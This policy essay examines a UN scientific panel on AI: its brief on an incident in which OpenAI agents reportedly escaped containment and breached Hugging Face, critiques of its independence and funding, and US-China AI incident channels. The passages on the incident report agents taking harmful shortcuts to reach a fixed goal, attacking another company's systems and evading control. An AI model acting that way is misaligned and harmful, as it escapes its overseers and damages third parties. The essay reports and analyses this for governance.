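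They dispute that the system malfunctioned. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces the rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They argue that the Panel's focus on misalignment shifted attention from the people who built and supervised the system to the system itself. They also ask why the members chose a case about agents, since the failures of secure design and oversight were familiar.

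Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language, such as the members' statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group. They reply that an agent's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training and instructions, and that readers should not infer intentions from it. They would rather governments relied on corporate liability, which does not require anyone to accept a disputed theory about catastrophic risk.

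In a note to its brief, the Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which it attributes to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel also discusses civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the cost of unsafe activity. It lists difficulties with this approach, such as proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company.

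These passages answer the claim that the Panel ignored corporate responsibility, but they don't fully answer the complaint about emphasis. A general note about language does little to correct a later sentence that attributes a motive to software. The press release has a similar weakness, since it says basic practices "were overlooked" without naming the company that overlooked them. The members could have named the company without recommending any policy.

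The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests. The Panel uses "misalignment" for agents that pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. A system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still do something its developer did not want, much as sales staff paid a bonus for every call may make many short, useless calls. The managers chose a bad bonus scheme, but the staff's behaviour is still worth studying.

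In practice, people disagree about what would prevent a repeat. If poor security was the main cause, OpenAI could largely solve the problem with known methods, and courts could punish neglect. If ordinary training methods also produce such behaviour, careful companies will face it too, and better security will only limit the damage. The missed warnings suggest that security was the main cause, but Bengio's comment that this was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals" suggests that training also played a part. Investigators would need access to the training data to say how much each contributed.

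#### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar criticism of the preliminary report in July. He compared its definition of AI with three earlier ones:

- In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy.
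- In 2023 the OECD dropped both phrases.
- In 2024 the European Union put "designed to operate" back into the definition in its AI Act, but left out "human-defined".
- In 2026 the Panel used neither phrase and wrote of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act".

Salvaggio argues that each change matters because governments copy such definitions into policy. He thinks the Panel's wording makes AI look as if nobody made it. He links this wording to Bengio's warnings about AI as a threat to human survival, and argues that such warnings advertise the industry's products by making them seem immensely powerful.

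He also quotes a sentence from the report that supports his position. In the chapter on human rights, the members write that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", not individual outputs. They also write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that teaching people about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility. The report does mention humans just after the definition, but as the source of the texts and images from which AI learns, not as its designers.

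His criticism of the wording is fair, but the wording may affect policy less than he fears. The EU's definition also omits human-defined objectives, yet the AI Act places enforceable duties on the companies that provide AI systems. The duties a law assigns, and to whom, affect accountability more than its definition of the technology does. In its next annual report, due in time for the second Dialogue, the Panel could still add one clause about the people who design and train these systems.

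### What an accident investigator could add

The Panel itself suggested the comparison with aviation. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, said in the press release that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, take charge of the wreckage and test its parts. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. Nobody has to adopt them, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

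| | The NTSB after an air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | The board | The investigators, within limits set by OpenAI | The Panel's members |
| Records | The board can compel them | What OpenAI supplied | What others had published |
| Staff | The board can make witnesses testify | No power to compel testimony | No power to compel testimony |
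| Testing the system | Investigators examine the aircraft | No access to the main model | No access |
| Control of the text | The board decides after hearing comments | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The members decide |
| Who must reply? | The transportation secretary | Nobody | Nobody |

The Panel's control over its subject and its text is valuable. OpenAI had the right to delete passages from the outside investigation, but not from the Panel's brief. But the Panel's members had less access than METR and Redwood, which had far less than an accident investigator has.

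Air accident investigators also depend on companies' expertise. The NTSB regularly lets aircraft manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because their engineers know the machines best. This is acceptable because the board controls the evidence and can demand whatever a company leaves out. Jackson and Ford report that METR's Ajeya Cotra wants something closer to that for AI, arguing that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

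Aviation also offers a partial answer to Tucker and colleagues. Accident investigators look for causes and leave liability to the courts, so studying a technical failure doesn't have to excuse the company. But investigators treat management as a possible cause. If an airline's mechanics had reported a fault three times before a crash, investigators would ask who received the reports and why the aircraft kept flying. A comparable report on OpenAI would explain what managers did with each warning between late May and early July.

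The Panel could ask such questions without new powers. It updates the brief on the same web page and keeps the earlier versions available. In the next version, the members could list the questions that the published evidence does not answer and invite OpenAI to reply by a set date. They could then publish the answers or note that none had arrived. OpenAI could refuse, but governments would see which questions it had declined to answer.

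Only national authorities could force an answer. The breach led the FBI to get involved, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Police can obtain records that the Panel cannot, but they look for crimes and may keep what they find confidential. A civilian investigator with a duty to publish would help the Panel more. If several countries had one, the Panel's members could compare the findings and look for patterns that no country can see alone.

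Until then, a review based on published evidence inadvertently gives an advantage to companies that disclose less. OpenAI let in outside investigators and published 37 pages about its own failure, which gave the Panel enough material for a critical brief. A competitor that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided one. Mandatory reporting would reduce this advantage, and the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the requirement covers systems on the European market, so it may not apply to an unreleased model that causes harm during a company's own tests.

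## Is the Panel independent enough to be trusted?

A reader who doubts the Panel's summary of 50 studies can look up the studies. A finding that a company ignored three safety warnings is much harder to check if only the reviewers saw the company's records. Such a finding could also drive away customers and lead victims to sue, so the company will search for any sign of bias. The choice of cases can look biased too. If reviewers examine OpenAI and never Google, people will ask whether any of them work for Google.

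A body that examines conduct needs more trust than one that summarises papers. The Panel's members moved towards examining conduct with their September brief on OpenAI. Their safeguards against outside influence suit scientists summarising research, but outsiders can check few of those safeguards.

### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel during the UN's open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to its FAQ. The selectors looked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and for a balance of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development. They also gave "due consideration" to people nominated by governments. Under resolution 79/325, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

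UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. Governments could oppose the list but were not given a longer one to choose from, so the real selection took place inside the UN. The FAQ gives the selection criteria but does not explain how the selectors weighed them.

The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations Information Center. The members will still be serving when governments consider in 2027 whether the Panel should continue. This gives them some reason to avoid offending governments before then.

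The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their nationalities. Grouped by UN region, 15 members are from Western Europe and other Western countries, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The members' workplaces are less evenly spread than their nationalities. Four of the eight Africans hold university posts in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The Iranian member teaches in Pittsburgh, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis. These people may understand two research cultures better than most of their colleagues. But counting members by nationality overstates how many work under the conditions that developing countries want the Panel to study.

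Most members are computer scientists. The others include a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online, a physician and a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. None of the published biographies mentions experience in auditing or accident investigation, which the Panel would need if governments asked it to review conduct.

### Members with other loyalties

About two thirds of the members work mainly at universities. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that four members work mainly at large US technology firms. He does not name them, but the UN's list includes one person each from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. At least two other members have senior roles at companies outside the US that work on AI.

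| Member | Company | How a conflict could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | It competes with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | It develops its own AI models |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | It sells AI agents to businesses |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank, a Russian bank | The Panel's July report lists its GigaChat models |
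| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing, a Spanish firm he co-founded | It sells AI software |

None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly. These members also know things that most professors do not, such as how a company decides that a model is ready for release. When the Panel summarises research, the other members can correct a colleague who is too lenient towards an employer.

The OpenAI brief shows why reviewing a company's conduct is different. A Microsoft employee on the Panel could have a reason to protect OpenAI, and a Google employee could have a reason to make it look careless. If OpenAI had given the Panel confidential records, it would also have risked a competitor's staff reading them. Oweke notes that governments of all kinds wanted to protect the Panel from the technology industry, and he doubts they have succeeded.

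Several members are also close to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national research agency. All serve on the Panel in a personal capacity, but a member who advises a ministry may find it awkward to judge that ministry's conduct.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

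Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations. They also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". As the Panel explains in its July report, this means each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about Panel work from any government or other source.

That promise covers orders but not incentives. An employee who owns shares in a company may want a report to be favorable to it without being told to.

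When the Co-Chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The delegate also wanted to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations.

Co-Chair Maria Ressa replied that members update their disclosures continually and work under confidentiality arrangements. She said the Panel gives support staff clear and limited roles and strictly controls who can attend meetings or see documents, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. She also said that members raise any suspicions of undue influence among themselves.

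These measures address the EU's worry about leaks. They do less for outsiders, who cannot see the disclosures or learn what the Panel did about them. Ressa also did not say in her answer when members must recuse themselves. Barral's colleagues already know that she works for Google DeepMind, so disclosing it to them adds nothing. A rule on whether she may help write about Google DeepMind or its competitors would be more useful.

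### Rules that governments left open

Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel's leaders to work out the rest. Developing countries had wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. The Global North firmly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel's work.

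Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio described the resulting methods to the Assembly in June. Members ranked the seven subject areas and joined the working groups that suited them best. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, volunteers from each working group formed an editorial group to handle urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

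In Madrid, the members also discussed what would happen if one of them rejected a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the report. They agreed that each member would read the whole text at the end and either sign off on it or refuse. The report would record any refusal, but no member could veto the majority's view, and in the end nobody refused.

This procedure is a sensible way to avoid deadlock, and it protects the report from a member who wants to shield an employer or a government. It is less good at showing smaller disagreements, because a member who doubts two sentences out of several hundred is unlikely to reject the whole text. Ressa told delegates that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a text towards the centre, and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Governments would learn more if they could also see which stronger claims some members wanted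 to make.

According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the Panel's secretariat to ODET, the UN's digital technology office, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. In practice, ODET coordinates the secretariat with help from others. The July report credits the office's head, Amandeep Gill, and eight other ODET staff, two of whom handle fundraising and logistics. The three United Nations University staff who helped with drafting remained employed by the university but answered to the Panel on content.

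### What the climate and biodiversity bodies do differently

The IPCC, which covers climate, and IPBES, which covers biodiversity, also ask scientists to assess research for governments. Oweke's comparison shows that both give governments a formal role in the process.

| Step | IPCC and IPBES | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | A plenary of all member states | The Panel's own leaders and members |
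| Who sets the questions? | Governments help to define them | The members, within the resolution |
| Who reviews drafts? | Governments and outside experts | Mainly the members themselves so far |
| Who approves the summary? | Governments | The members |
| How long does a cycle take? | Six to seven years at the IPCC, three at IPBES | One year, with briefs in between |

Governments that approve a summary can hardly dismiss it afterwards as the opinion of a few professors. They can also object when scientists have ignored conditions in their countries. Long cycles give reviewers time to find mistakes, and a few more weeks of review might have caught the errors in the Panel's July report.

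Government approval takes time and sometimes makes a report less clear. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line, and Oweke writes that this has become harder as climate change has become more political. Scientists remain responsible for the evidence, but they may have to defend a plain sentence against an oil-exporting country that wants a vaguer one.

The Panel avoids that bargaining and can move much faster. Its members published the OpenAI brief ten weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face. On IPBES's three-year cycle, a report on the same incident might not have appeared until 2029. But governments have never endorsed the brief, so any of them can ignore it without contradicting itself. Oweke also points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That is a particular weakness when the Panel uses a brief, rather than the annual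 report, to examine a company.

While governments were negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, suggested a middle course. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have a separate Advisory Council review the annual report. The Council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions and change the wording by a two-thirds majority. It would approve the final text by the same majority if consensus failed. No single government could then block a finding, but two thirds of the Council could still delete a true one.

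Government approval would be especially harmful in a review of conduct, because the United States would have a say in the wording of a finding about OpenAI, and China in the wording of one about DeepSeek. The IPCC's thorough review of drafts and its formal handling of conflicts of interest are the parts of its design worth copying.

### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned him to lead it, according to the British document *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advise him on it.

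He already knew the evidence on advanced AI and how to run a large international assessment, which probably helped a group of strangers finish a report in three months.

The double role becomes a problem when the Panel relies on the Safety Report, as it does in its criticism of developers' safety testing. A reader who finds the same point in both documents may think that two groups have confirmed it, when one has only cited the other. Panel members who thought the Safety Report contained a mistake would also have to tell their own Co-Chair.

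Bengio is also Co-President of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The Panel's first brief covers a closely related subject, and warnings about AI agents may make LawZero's work seem more urgent. The same concern applies to almost any expert on a risk, since people tend to study what worries them. It is still a reason for someone else to lead the Panel's discussion of how much space to give loss of control.

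The July report cites work by at least six Panel members besides Bengio, including Bernhard Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone. This is normal in scientific assessments, because the UN chose these members partly for their published work. Still, reviewers from outside the Panel should check how the members treated their own papers.

### The criticism from Umeå

In a critique published on 8 July 2026, one week after the Panel released its report, Tucker and colleagues argue that the public has to take the Panel's independence from both industry and governments on trust. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel and do not doubt the integrity of its prominent members.

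They point out that the Panel names its donors but not the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. It had also not published members' individual declarations. They contrast this with three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
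- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues recommend the European approach for the Panel. That seems right for a body that may criticise companies by name. The IPCC's system could work for research summaries, because its committee can act on a conflict without making it public. But a company that objects to a finding would not be satisfied to hear that a committee had checked the reviewers' finances and found no problem.

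Other parts of the critique are weaker. The Panel's findings need no UN approval and its members choose the subjects of their briefs, although Tucker and colleagues write that it is unclear whether governments filter the Panel's texts and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. Its control over its agenda is less certain, however, because it has offered to take on tasks from member states, and a request from a major donor might be hard to refuse.

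They also argue that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their example of the estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks is not a strong one, because the report draws on work by METR, an independent group. The objection fits better where the Panel cites a company's own account of what its model can do. Readers could judge such passages more easily if the report marked them.

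Tucker and colleagues are most persuasive when they criticize the report's priorities. They think it gives catastrophic risks from advanced AI too much room and everyday harms too little, and that this emphasis resembles the research interests of some prominent members. The imbalance is debatable, since the report devotes whole chapters to human rights, jobs and children. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had picked the most pressing themes for policy, but he did not explain how they had ranked them. Without that explanation, the Panel cannot easily rebut the suspicion that members' own interests shaped the report.

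In June, Ressa described disclosures and closed meetings, which addresses some of these concerns about how the Panel protects itself, but not the request to let outsiders check. In October, Tucker and colleagues, including three of the five earlier authors, named the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of four problems with its brief on OpenAI.

Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the July article, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors. The article discloses both facts at the end. Neither undermines its argument, and readers can take both into account. The Panel could give its own readers the same kind of information.

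### Money and the *Byline Times* investigation

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their donations. The Panel's secretariat says it could not have done its work without these donors. Tucker and colleagues say the fund's wealth comes from the technology sector and note that all three countries are rich.

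A more serious allegation followed on 25 September, four days after the OpenAI brief. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it had assessed. According to the headline, the companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's inquiries.

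The Panel itself has documented that it takes money from the four donors. The ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic are the newspaper's finding, and they are different from money from the companies themselves. A donor might back a company, regret it and pay for research that criticises it. Showing that anyone used these ties to change what the Panel wrote would take further evidence, such as a draft that became milder after a donor had seen it.

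The brief gives mixed evidence of the Panel's independence. Panel members wrote that basic security practices had been overlooked, a criticism that an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted. But critics such as Salvaggio think that warnings about immensely powerful AI also advertise the industry's products, so a harsh tone does not prove independence.

A body with 40 working experts will always have conflicts of interest, and disclosure exists to reveal them, so the acknowledgement that *Byline Times* reported is not necessarily an admission of wrongdoing. The important question is whether the member now steps aside, the Panel returns the money, or everyone carries on as before.

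### What the Panel can change by itself

Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies, three of which they consider within the Panel's power: publishing its methods, opening up its deliberations and showing disagreement. They leave managing interests and structuring the Panel's funding to governments and the UN. That division understates what the Panel can do about conflicts of interest, since its leaders write its rules of procedure and nothing in the resolution prevents members from publishing their own declarations of interest.

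The members could take several steps before their first full annual report, which is due for the Dialogue in May 2027:

- **Declarations.** Each member could publish employers, shareholdings, grants and government posts on the UN's page about the Panel.
- **Stepping aside.** Members could agree not to draft or edit passages about their employer, its direct competitors or companies in which they hold shares. Each brief could list who had stepped aside.
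- **Chairing.** Ressa or a Vice-Chair could lead whenever the Panel weighs evidence from the International AI Safety Report.
- **Outside review.** The Panel could send a draft brief to reviewers for two weeks and later publish their comments with its replies. Bengio has said that it may set up a way to consult people beyond its membership.
- **Disagreement.** The final sign-off could allow dissent on a single finding as well as refusal of the whole text.

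None of this would cost much. Tucker and colleagues also want full records of meetings, which are harder to justify because scientists may speak less frankly about a powerful company or their own government if they expect their words to appear online. The Panel could publish its decisions and reasons but keep individual remarks private.

Some problems are beyond the members' control, since they cannot move their secretariat out of ODET, make donors pay into a common fund, or choose their successors. If governments ever want reviews of named developers, they could appoint a separate group of reviewers who neither work for nor own shares in an AI company. Experts from Microsoft or Google could still explain to that group how such companies work, but they would have no vote on its conclusions.

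## Will the United States and China accept a larger role?

A UN review of advanced AI would mostly examine companies from the United States and China. Better rules on conflicts of interest would not help much if those two governments refused to answer the reviewers.

The votes, delegations and agreements of the United States and China are better evidence of what they will accept than their speeches. The United States let the founding resolution pass in August 2025 and has opposed the two bodies since, yet it has agreed to warn China about serious AI accidents. China has backed the UN's role, which has had few drawbacks for China so far because the first company the Panel examined in detail was American.

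### The vote on the Panel's members

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

The Assembly held a recorded vote at the American delegate's request. She called both bodies an overreach and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She rejected the whole project, regardless of who the members were.

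Ukraine abstained because its delegate, who supported the Panel, objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing his links to a large state-owned bank. That left only two countries outright opposed, one of which is home to most of the companies a reviewer would want to examine.

China neither opposed the list nor abstained. Its delegate asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Britain's request had more to do with review than anything the United States or China said. Its delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

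At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects and investigates UN agencies, and nobody asked for a vote. The United States does not object to independent inspection of the UN itself.

### Geneva and Shanghai

After losing the vote, the United States still went to Geneva in July, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than anyone senior. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". The European Union sent Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, who asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

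Tanner and colleagues name no Chinese speaker at the Dialogue. They give much more space to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China hosted in Shanghai later that month. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that President Xi Jinping gave the keynote and devoted one of its four parts to safety. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and said that AI must always stay under human control.

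China's leader endorsed more safety measures in Shanghai than the American adviser did in Geneva, but he did so at a conference his own government runs. China's most visible work at the UN is on access to AI. In May 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). This work wins support among developing countries without exposing any Chinese company to questions.

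### The Security Council briefing

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the 23 September 2026 ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France justified the subject by pointing out that AI spreads expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that people can use for attack as well as peaceful work. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that week, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

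*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's Co-Chair, called for governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as the invited speakers. Representatives of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been expected to brief the Security Council, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), but Xinhua's report does not list either of them among the speakers.

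The five permanent members, any of which can veto a Council resolution, want different things:

- France asked governments to write common rules under the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.
- Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and to prepare better for accidents.
- Russia said that states should set controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.
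- The United States rejected a pause in development and any drift towards global governance.
- China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

Fu Cong gave the most detailed statement of the Chinese position, and Xinhua published it the next day. He proposed better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, and joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. He wanted humans to keep the final say over military AI. He also asked governments to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support.

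Much of the speech was about trade. Fu said countries have the right to choose their own AI products, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force them to take sides. He was probably targeting American export controls and technology partnerships. China therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a universal forum, where it can seek support against restrictions on its industry.

Emergency response is the part of the proposal closest to a consultative function. As Xinhua reports it, however, the proposal does not name a body to run the emergency system or require a government to answer when another asks what went wrong. A country could therefore support every item on Fu's list and still refuse to discuss any of its models.

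Secretary-General António Guterres asked more of governments when he addressed the Council on 24 November. He said they must use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, and he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At the same debate, Fu asked states to work together so that new technologies benefit humanity (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

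### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have engaged more with each other on AI outside the UN than either has with the Panel or the Dialogue. Their last official talks on AI before 2026 took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

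They trace the revival of interest to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company's programme for repairing such flaws grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". Expectations for the first round were low. In July the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

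US and Chinese economic officials met in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI's risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

#### What they agreed

Each government announced the result in its own statement. The main terms are only three sentences long on each side, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

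- The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".
- China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, a next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

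The word "next" suggests that both sides counted the New York talks as the first exchange. Neither statement defines "incident", which matters more than the different names. A government could take "incident" to mean only an AI system escaping its developer's control, or it could include a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious code.

The two countries' commitments on AI are legally weak. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that it had produced no formal agreement on AI. The statements that followed announced parallel intentions, which either government could drop without breaking a treaty. The summit dealt more formally with military accidents, as the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and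 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to open a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

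#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

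*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an upbeat tone when the two leaders met. They kept to their positions on AI. According to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

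The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The announcement resembles one from 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander write that in 2024 neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

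In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any alert sent through the new channel. Other countries might not hear of an alert anyway, since the announced terms do not require either government to publish one.

### Does the incident channel perform a consultative function?

The arrangement between Washington and Beijing has some of the elements of consultation but lacks others.

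| What consultation needs | What the governments have announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A standing routine | A dialogue and a direct channel | Published dates after November 2026 and named contacts |
| A way to raise concerns | Prompt warnings about incidents involving a country's own models | A procedure for complaining about the other country's models |
| Clarification | An exchange of views and testing methods | A duty to reply to questions |
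| An attempt to settle | The aim of preventing misunderstandings | Any agreed step after an alert |

The second row is the most important. Under the arrangement Bessent describes, a government tells its rival about trouble with its own models. If an American AI agent ran out of control inside a Chinese power company's network, a call within an hour might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. But the country where the problem began would decide whether and when to report it.

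Two disputes from 2026 show what falls outside such a system. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba told its staff to stop using it. In Washington, people argued about whether Chinese firms had distilled American models by training their own systems on those models' output. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

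The United States and China each complained about the other's conduct, and each complaint depended partly on facts that technical experts could examine. With a working consultative procedure, China could have sent Washington its evidence of a backdoor, and American officials could have asked Anthropic for an explanation and passed it on. The published terms of the September arrangement don't provide for either step.

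The Hugging Face incident would also have tested the arrangement. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents. But no government has said whether such an incident, with no reported Chinese victim, would require a call to Beijing.

The channel is therefore a promise to notify, supported by occasional talks. It could become a consultative body without a treaty if officials on both sides began to ask each other questions and answer them routinely. Xiao recommends starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and adding a technical working group that meets regularly. She also points out that officials have the authority to manage a crisis, while much of the knowledge is in companies and universities. Officials handling an emergency must be able to reach engineers who understand the model at any hour.

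Experts disagree about how much to ask of the United States and China. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would place some constraints on both countries' AI development. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are premature. They would limit talks to regular exchanges among technical experts, with nothing traded in return, and perhaps a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens.

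Their approach has the best chance of surviving the next quarrel over chips, because neither side has made a concession it could withdraw. But it gives neither government a reason to reveal anything embarrassing. Once trust improves a little, the two could add a small reciprocal duty, such as answering within a week any question about a serious incident.

### Would it feed the UN bodies or replace them?

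Unlike a UN meeting, a private channel lets Washington and Beijing speak within hours, in secret, and about military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue must leave aside. If the channel works, both governments will have less need to raise their most serious worries about each other at the UN.

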